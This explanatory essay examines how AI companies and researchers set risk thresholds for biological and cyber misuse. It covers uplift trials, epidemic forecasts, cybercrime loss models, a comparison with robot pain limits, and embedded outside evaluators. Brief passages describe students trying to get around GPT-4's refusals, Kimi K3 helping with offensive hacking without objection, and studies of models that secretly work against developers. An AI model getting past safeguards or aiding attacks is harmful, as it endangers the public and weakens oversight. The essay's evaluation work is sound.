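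The correction is good practice when the goal is to avoid announcing a drug that doesn't work, but it is less suitable for a test meant to warn of danger. OpenAI itself argued that missing a real danger could be far more harmful than a false alarm.

It is hard to tell whether GPT-4 really helped experts more than students, because the experts used a version that never refused dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version and spent time trying to get around its refusals.

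OpenAI used a score of 8 out of 10 to mark increased concern, but admitted it didn't know how large an increase in scores would be dangerous.

### How an uplift of 2.53 led to stronger safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic published a trial with a numerical threshold in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document that reports the company's tests of the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

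The group with only the internet averaged 25%. A group that also had Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and a group with the more capable Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. The uplift, or ratio to the internet-only average, was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant still made critical mistakes.

According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 or more would add significant risk. The card doesn't show how the company arrived at either figure. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, which is in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered this "sufficiently close" to the limit that the company could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold.

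That was a sensible way to read such a small trial. The card gives a margin of ±13 points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If these are 95% margins, the true ratio could be from about 1.4 to 4.4. If they are standard deviations, the range is roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which still includes 2.8.

The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If that group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 plans would have given an uplift of about 2.9, above the limit. No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5 in this trial, because a perfect score is only four times 25%. Anthropic also expressed that threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible too, because the largest possible gain was 75 points.

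Other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. On one of two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic took as a sign of dangerous capability. On the other it scored 0.72, in a middle zone that called for more evaluation. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, below the threshold of 27. Deloitte's specialists thought that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but that its errors would have stopped many people from succeeding.

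Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections but applied them anyway. Automated filters screened for dangerous biological questions and answers, and the company paid outsiders to find ways past them. More than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, protected the model's weights from theft. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if later tests showed that the model did not need them.

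In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company was not certain Opus 4 posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out. He worried that the model could help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon. Caution was easier because the company had started building the safeguards before it had a model that needed them, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes.

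*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, concludes that the tests were not strong evidence that AI lets amateurs develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in acting on them. Both conclusions seem right, because a company can reasonably take precautions without proof that the harm will occur.

A weakness of small trials is that the outcome depends largely on whether safety or danger has to be proved. With 8 to 10 people per group, few results could prove either. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, but without the stronger protections. If the margins in the card are 95% margins, Sonnet 4's true uplift could have been as high as 3.0, which is also above the limit. Anthropic had other reasons to think Sonnet 4 less dangerous, including Deloitte's view that it was clearly weaker than Opus 4, so both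 decisions depended heavily on the company's judgement.

Caution also has drawbacks for legitimate users. When the filters on Anthropic's later model Fable 5 detect a restricted biology task, they send the request to a less capable model. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it accepted this trade-off because misuse could be catastrophic.

### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

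Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, and at first sight they contradict each other. Both gave novices several leading models from mid-2025.

In the first trial, novices worked only at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The researchers describe this as "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is a ratio of odds.

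The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which expert scores existed, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, the best model scored 61% alone and the novices using AI scored 42%.

In the one task set where AI did not help, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for a virology problem. The control group scored 58%, compared with 53% for the group with AI. The researchers suspect that the models' main advantage would have been finding the paper. If they are right, a novice with a good reading list may gain little from a model.

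The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks of four-hour sessions. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which involve basic skills that someone would also need to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got equipment and a list of supplies, but no instructions or teaching. Staff shuffled the samples from both groups before grading them, so the graders couldn't tell who had used AI.

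Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The partial results slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and people with AI were more likely to reach 21 of them. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

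The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because the actual rates were lower, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but only weak evidence that they gave no help.

| Trial | Participants | Stand-in task | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
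|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers | – | 0.88 points higher (experts), 0.25 (students), out of 10 | Not significant |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | Written plan | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |
| Zhang and colleagues, several models | 57 novices | Computer-based problems | About 5% | Over 17% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, several models | 153 novices | Three laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

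### Written plans and real experiments

AI helped novices a lot on written tasks but little or not at all in the laboratory. The simplest explanation is that laboratory work needs skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising healthy cells by eye. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't spot, particularly about which DNA pieces and chemicals to use.

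Some of the gap may come from how people used the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots might not have helped much.

Before the laboratory results came out, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) had already called written trials "imperfect proxies", but argued that they show it is plausible for AI to help a non-expert more than the internet does. Anthropic had also run a laboratory trial with eight people in 2024. It found no uplift from AI, but everyone did surprisingly well with or without it, which led Anthropic to suspect that hands-on skill was less of a barrier than many people thought. The protocols in that trial were fairly basic, and the low success rates in the larger trial suggest that hands-on skill is still a serious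 barrier for harder work.

AI companies helped pay for the larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, which had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The Forum did not control the design, and the blinded grading would have made the result difficult to bias.

A laboratory trial still only approximates what a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues made the work easier by supplying the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and by splitting it into separate tasks. But participants could work only four hours a day for eight weeks, and someone determined to do harm could take much longer. These differences cause errors in opposite directions that may not cancel out, and nobody has measured either.

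### People who already know some biology

Most of these trials involve novices, but AI may be more useful to people who can spot its mistakes. Anthropic's newer trials therefore test trained biologists. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons background wrote a protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point list and checked for 18 mistakes, any of which would make the procedure fail. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the card, gives average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the model working alone with extra tools. Anthropic stresses that a large gap would remain between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

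The company also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. A score of 2 was for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and the company had decided that a median of 2 would be a meaningful sign that the model had reached the lower threshold. The median was 2, but Anthropic still found it "hard to be confident" whether the model had crossed the threshold, and applied the safeguards.

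In 2026 the Florida radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic now believed its 2025 models, including Opus 4, had been well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company said the evidence was "no longer certain" for its current models. Anthropic had designed its 2025 safeguards mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, so the later assessment of sophisticated users doesn't show that those safeguards were unnecessary.

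### Results that arrive after the model

AI models, unlike pain thresholds, change while researchers are analysing a trial. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended, so participants did most of their work with older models. By the end of 2026, each of the companies involved had released much stronger models.

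Hong and colleagues accept this and say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. They want repeated trials, which would be expensive. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. It listed none for OpenAI, presumably because the GPT-4 study was by then too old to count.

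Companies may also lose interest in how much AI helps novices once their safeguards are in place. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company may skip uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier. Anthropic has "conservatively treated" earlier models as past the lower threshold, and gives the new one the same protections. This is reasonable as long as the safeguards work, but it means the company no longer needs to find out how much its models help. In the computer-based study, about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, though those were 2025 models.

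### Epidemic risk as experts judge it

None of these trials measures the chance of an epidemic, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI abilities and safeguards would change that chance.

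The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and to 1.25% if AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The latter figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. On these estimates, these safeguards would remove most of the added risk.

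Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. By their own estimates, the experts should then have put the risk near 1.5%. Yet when the institute later surveyed 77 people about the laboratory trial, the median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys may have had different respondents, but people can also easily overstate in advance how much a test result would alarm them.

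*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, tries to connect trials to risk more explicitly. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% under two conditions: AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and it also helps them plan an attack. The added harm is the rise in probability multiplied by the average death toll $D$:

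$$(0.010 - 0.0015) \times D \approx 12{,}000 \text{ deaths a year}.$$

This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. At the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, or by 11 percentage points. Based on the trial, a rise of ten points is therefore unlikely for mid-2025 models but not quite ruled out. The trial's tasks were also easier than making influenza.

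The 77 respondents had expected AI to help more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

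The respondents behind these medians disagreed widely. Before the results came out, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. By comparison, the most and least sensitive fingertips in Mainz differed only about eightfold. The range of forecasts narrowed after the respondents saw the trial's results, but by then they had also seen one another's forecasts, which tends to make people's answers converge whether or not they are right.

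## Cybersecurity: from test scores to expected damage

People who estimate the risk of a man-made epidemic have few past cases to study, but cybercrime causes financial losses every day. A cybersecurity threshold could therefore start from current losses and limit how much AI may add to them. This would be a true risk threshold because it would set a maximum for harm. To apply it, a developer would need to know the current losses and how much an AI model with a given test result would add to them.

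### What cybercrime costs now

Published estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) compared 27 estimates, 20 of which they calculated themselves from other organisations' data. They estimate the cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

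They put little trust in the highest estimates, which come from three models that the research organisation RAND published in 2018. Two of the models leave out the probability of an attack, and one of those treats every asset as vulnerable, including cornfields. The third gives an estimate of $22.5 trillion, or about 22% of the world economy, because it applies the losses from some 900 unusually costly incidents to whole industries.

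The $500 billion has three parts:

- **Businesses, $200 billion.** In a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% reported a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those suffered a harmful outcome. The worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. Spread over all businesses, that is about $726 each.
- **Individuals, $200 billion.** Breen and colleagues asked about 10,000 American adults in 2020 about six types of cybercrime. The average loss was $49 per adult, including those who lost nothing.
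- **Prevention, $100 billion.** Market researchers put yearly spending on cybersecurity at roughly $200 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues assume that half goes to prevention and that the business figure already covers the rest.

Getting from a survey to a world total takes several more steps. For businesses, Lukosiute and colleagues multiply by 3 to cover incidents other than the worst one, by 1.4 million British businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to go from Britain to the world:

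$$726 \times 3 \times 1.4\text{ million} \times 1.8 \times 32 \approx 176\text{ billion dollars},$$

which they round up to $200 billion.

The factor of 3 is a guess. Businesses that reported a breach or attack had about 20 a year on average. If only the worst one cost anything, the total would be about $59 billion, and if all 20 were equally costly, it would be about $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues think the true total is nearer the lower figure because a few incidents probably cause most of the damage.

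The figure for individuals is also fragile. More than three quarters of the $49 comes from bank and card fraud, and only about 1% of respondents, roughly 110 people, had lost money to it. The six crimes in the survey made up 30% of American complaints about cybercrime against individuals in 2019, but only 14% in 2024. The table in *Global Cybercrime Damages* lists the newer share, but the calculation beside it uses the older one. With 14%, individual losses would be about $440 billion and the total about $740 billion, which is still inside the interval.

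### How large a rise would matter

If the baseline is $500 billion, a 20% rise adds $100 billion a year, which approaches the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A 2% rise adds $10 billion, and a 0.2% rise adds $1 billion, the figure in California's SB 53. But that law counts only single incidents, so thousands of extra frauds that together cost $1 billion would not meet its definition.

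Lukosiute and colleagues think company frameworks similarly overlook some risks because they concentrate on single disasters. Even the notorious WannaCry attack of 2017 cost at most about $10 billion. The EU's code of practice refers to "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which could cover a wave of smaller attacks.

The baseline is so uncertain that, across its 90% interval, adding $100 billion could mean a rise of anywhere from 10% to 100%. Lukosiute and colleagues concede that nobody could detect a 20% rise in such uncertain totals. They suggest that a standing panel of experts look for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in how many people fraud gangs employ.

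Repeating the same survey every year might also help. A constant error, such as being off by a factor of 3, would distort the total but not the percentage change. The British survey would need to be larger, though, because it collected cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses.

### Why a capability test is not enough

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, criticises thresholds that depend only on how well a model can hack in tests, without considering losses. A yes-or-no cut-off treats a model just below the line as safe and one just above it as dangerous, although the two may pose almost the same risk. Company thresholds also tend to concentrate on rare feats, such as breaking into a fully protected network without human help, so they could miss a model that makes ordinary fraud a little cheaper for thousands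 of criminals.

A few developers have proposed numerical thresholds. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework set a threshold at a doubling of productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped it for unknown reasons. Both are easier to check than "sufficient uplift", but they aren't tied to an amount of damage.

The Berkeley researchers propose using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that lead to it. Their example is about phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or money. It estimates the probability that an employee opens a malicious email from variables such as how well AI writes, how good the email filters are and how fast defenders adapt.

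Here is a simplified version of the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose employees open 50% of expertly written messages and 10% of the others. If 30% of messages are expertly written, employees open 22% overall (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%). If a new AI model raises that share to 80%, they open 42%. When researchers get new evidence, they change the relevant number and recalculate everything that depends on it.

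The Berkeley example stops when the email is opened, before anyone has lost money. The researchers acknowledge that there is still no standard way to turn test results into probabilities. They also regard deciding what level of risk is intolerable as a question for society rather than statistics.

### From a score to a loss

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, continue the chain as far as money. They model nine types of attack, from amateur fraud to espionage by states. For each type, the expected yearly loss is

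$$L = N \times a \times p \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ the average damage from a success. Their method goes roughly like this:

1. Give the AI model a set of hacking tasks, ranked by difficulty, and find the hardest one it can solve.
2. Ask experts how likely attackers would be to get through each stage of an attack if they had a model that could solve that task.
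3. Multiply the stages together, since an attack fails if any stage fails. Small gains add up quickly. If a model raises the success rate of each of five stages from 50% to 60%, the whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time instead of 3.1%.
4. Ask experts how many more people would attack, and how often.
5. Ask experts how much damage each successful attack would do, and multiply everything to get the yearly loss.
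6. Repeat the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, to get a spread of possible losses.

A regulator or company can then compare the result with the loss it expects without AI. The links in this chain have very different support:

| Link | Basis |
|---|---|
| From AI model to test score | Data |
| From test score to success at each stage | Expert estimates |
| From stages to the whole attack | Calculation that assumes every stage must succeed |
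| Number of attackers and attempts | Incident data and expert review for the baseline, expert estimates for AI's effect |
| Damage per attack | Incident data and expert review for the baseline, expert estimates for AI's effect |
| Tolerated rise in losses | Judgement |

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect for one of the nine attack types. To produce estimates at scale, Murray and colleagues also had language models act as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. They also disagreed more as the tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models, which a threshold is meant to identify.

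Murray and colleagues found no suitable test of how well a model deceives people, so they had to judge even that skill from scores on technical tasks.

Their results suggest that the AI of 2025 raised the expected loss for seven of the nine attack types. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, but argue that publishing them lets experts pinpoint where they disagree.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* applies a similar method to self-spreading programs that destroy data. It identifies one rare technical skill as the main bottleneck and estimates the added damage if AI gave that skill to a quarter of moderately skilled attackers. This condition is easier to connect to harm than a percentage score on a mixed set of tasks. But the estimate relies partly on a pilot survey of experts and forecasters, and on assumptions about how many people would want to cause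 such damage.

### One score, two decisions

The numbers in this example are invented. One type of fraud costs $2 billion a year, and a regulator will tolerate a 10% rise, or $200 million. A new model scores 20 points higher on a hacking test than the models criminals already use. One expert thinks each extra point raises losses by 0.2%, and another thinks 1%.

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
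| Rise in losses per point | 0.2% | 1% |
| Rise for 20 points | 4% | 20% |
| Extra loss per year | $80 million | $400 million |
| Decision | Release | Do not release |

The decision changes at 0.5% per point. A more accurate test would hardly help. If the score is off by two points in either direction, the first expert's estimate ranges from 3.6% to 4.4% and the second's from 18% to 22%, so neither decision changes. The regulator needs evidence about how scores relate to losses.

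The baseline matters more if the regulator sets the limit in dollars rather than as a percentage. If the fraud really costs $10 billion a year, the first expert's 4% comes to $400 million, which is still within a 10% limit but is twice a $200 million limit.

### What a hacking score implies

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and the results illustrate the problem. On a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

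The 60% figure does not measure Kimi K3's relative danger, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, and an attacker who gets halfway may do little damage. The agencies' verbal conclusion is more informative. They judged the model able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone directs it and provides initial access. This identifies the likely victims, but not the number of attacks or the size of the losses.

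Anterola and colleagues nevertheless calibrate a cyber threshold by combining results from a simulated corporate network with the $500 billion baseline. They acknowledge that such results do not directly estimate criminals' success, but consider them the best public stand-in.

Safeguards matter as well as skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive tasks without objection.

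In October 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, and reported that it had removed cyberattack material from the training. This cut the new model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K3 had scored 33%.

The drop could greatly reduce an attack's chance of success or barely change it, depending on how many tasks the attack requires and how many tries the attacker gets. The model's success rate fell by about a tenth, from 90.5% to 81%, while its failure rate doubled. Suppose an attack requires five such tasks in a row, with one try at each and the same chance of success every time. The chance of completing it falls from 61% to 35%. If the attack requires only one task and the attacker gets three independent tries, the chance falls from 99.9% to 99.3%.

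The effect also depends on what criminals would use otherwise. The new model scores 48 points higher than Kimi K3 and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the removal, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. Even that may make little difference if criminals can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

The removal was still worth doing, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that companies rarely measure and deliberately reduce such a skill before releasing a model's weights. But we cannot determine from the two scores alone how much harm the removal prevented.

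### Defenders, hidden losses and changing crimes

Critics can object that defenders use the same models, so a model that helps criminals might still reduce losses overall. Lukosiute and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that the protection is uneven. Large companies and rich countries spend the most on security, while small businesses, hospitals and poorer countries may fall behind.

An experiment by Heiding and colleagues, cited by the Berkeley researchers, shows how wide the gap could be. People clicked on links in 54% of the AI-written phishing messages, compared with 12% of ordinary ones. An AI model also detected about 97% of phishing messages. If a filter worked that well in practice, people protected by it would click on only about 1.5% of the AI-written messages that criminals sent. People without it would click four and a half times as often as they do on ordinary phishing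 messages. Average losses could fall while the least protected people lost more, so a threshold based only on total losses would not account for the harm to them.

Another objection is that many victims never report their losses. Losses reported to the FBI came to $16.6 billion in 2024. Scaled up to the world, that implies annual losses of about $630 billion if a tenth of cybercrime reaches the FBI, or $70 billion if nine tenths does. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore prefer surveys, which reach people whether or not they reported a loss. They add that including any harm they left out would raise the baseline, so a smaller percentage rise would reach a given dollar limit.

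That reply is only partly convincing. Surveys do miss break-ins that victims haven't noticed, and one Chinese state-sponsored campaign stayed inside some networks for up to five years. But victims sometimes get their money back after reporting a loss, so reported losses can overstate the final damage. The $500 billion could therefore be too high or too low.

Past rates may not hold either. Recorded phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. This period starts more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't explain all of the growth. A regulator who compared today's losses with those of 2020 would blame AI for crimes that would have happened anyway. A fair comparison would be with the losses that would occur today without the new model, which nobody can observe.

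The Berkeley researchers propose to keep updating the network as evidence comes in. This requires regular work, because new kinds of crime may need new variables as well as new numbers. Murray and colleagues instead tie their estimates to the difficulty of test tasks, so they can assess a new model from its score without consulting the experts again. That works only while the test still contains tasks that models fail. On a test where a model already scores 90.5%, even a far more capable successor can gain at most 9.5 points.

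## Which parts of the robot method carry over to AI

We can split setting a limit into eight steps, beginning with choosing which harm to prevent and ending with revising the limit. Safety bodies and AI companies both go through these steps, but they use very different evidence.

| Step | Robots | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an endpoint | First slight pain for pressure limits, minor injury for force limits | A weapon that kills many people, or a very costly cyberattack |
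| Find a measurable stand-in | A small plunger that presses until it hurts | Written plans, harmless laboratory tasks, simulated networks |
| Sample people | 100 volunteers in Mainz | 8 to 153 people per trial, or none when the model works alone |
| Pick a percentile or margin | The 75th percentile of pain onset | Words such as "significantly", or a ratio such as 2.8 |
| Extend to untested conditions | Double the clamping limit for impacts | Expert estimates of what attackers would do |
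| Convert to something an engineer can control | Robot speed, from two masses and a spring | Filters, protection of the weights, the decision to release |
| Check it in the field | A measuring device on the finished installation | Tests before release, and outside evaluators at some companies |
| Revise | The 2016 limits, unchanged in 2025 | Nine versions of Anthropic's policy in three years |

The Mainz volunteers represented possible victims, so a cautious robot limit has to protect unusually sensitive people. People in an AI uplift trial represent possible attackers, so a cautious AI limit has to assume unusually capable ones. Some industries already adjust their limits to the people at risk. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. The AI equivalent would be a stricter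 limit for a model that anyone can download than for one that only vetted biologists can use.

Turning a limit into something an engineer can control is much cruder for AI than for robots. If a robot hits 10% too hard, an engineer can slow it by about 10% and measure again. An AI developer can add filters, secure the model's weights or delay the release, but nobody knows how much each measure lowers the risk. Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material comes closest to the robot case, because the company could at least measure the drop in the model's hacking score. Precise limits are less useful when developers can't make precise adjustments, so AI companies probably lose less by using rough thresholds than robot makers would.

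### What AI developers could borrow

The most useful part of the robot method is probably its choice of an endpoint well below serious harm. The Mainz team could test 100 people because slight pain does no lasting damage, and a limit based on pain leaves some room for error before a bone breaks.

AI companies follow this approach only in part. They intend their thresholds to trigger before anyone gets hurt, and METR calls Anthropic's research threshold an "early warning threshold". But most company thresholds describe abilities that are already dangerous. A lower endpoint in biology might be novices completing a harmless laboratory procedure. In cybersecurity, it might be a rise in losses from ordinary fraud, which happens often enough to measure.

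A low endpoint will cause more false alarms, much as robot makers complain that pain limits slow down harmless machines. A company could therefore start with a mild response, such as a larger trial, and save the most expensive safeguards for a higher threshold.

AI developers could also publish test protocols that others can repeat. Because the Magdeburg team could copy the Mainz plunger, it was able to show that the two laboratories' results agreed on force but not on pressure. In AI, the two large novice trials of 2026 described their designs in detail, but Anthropic did not show how it arrived at its limit of 2.8.

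EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Solaiman added that repeating a test may require the model's weights, and that the software around a model can let a weak model beat a stronger one. Like the size of the plunger in a pain test, that software affects the result, so a developer should describe it. Publishing every biological task could help an attacker, but a developer can safely give the number of participants, the time allowed and how it chose the limit.

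ISO called most of its 2016 limits provisional and explained that better data did not exist yet. AI companies revise their thresholds so often that all are provisional in practice. Anthropic's changelog gives reasons for its changes, but companies rarely say in advance what evidence would change a number. ISO didn't either, which may be one reason its limits have lasted a decade. Anthropic could have written, for example, that its limit of 2.8 came from a single threat analysis and that it would review the figure after a trial with at least 200 people.

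The Mainz researchers reported a range of percentiles and left ISO's committee to choose the limit. AI practice mostly lacks this separation between measuring and choosing. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, and the largest developers now write their own thresholds and run many of the tests.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 experts surveyed in late 2024 generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a model had crossed a threshold. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold, so a mixed panel would still have to debate where to set it. ISO's committee was such a panel, and it never publicly explained why it chose the 75th percentile.

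### Outside evaluators in late 2026

A second laboratory revealed the biggest known problem with the robot limits by repeating the measurements. In late 2026, AI companies began to allow similar checks.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes, the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices, use company equipment, and have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

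OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
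- **Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says plainly that this is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce will study at least one internal model but cannot publish results about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

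In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Both points are fair. The terms don't match the promise, but they give outsiders more information than most AI companies have before.

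Outside reviewers can find mistakes even with limited access. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a case in which AI greatly speeds up research before automating all of it. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. In the robot research, the Magdeburg team also found an error in others' work, the mislabelled percentiles in the Mainz journal paper.

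The Magdeburg researchers, however, did not need permission from Mainz and could publish their results. METR's autumn study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic depended on the company for both permission and publication. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and other research. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

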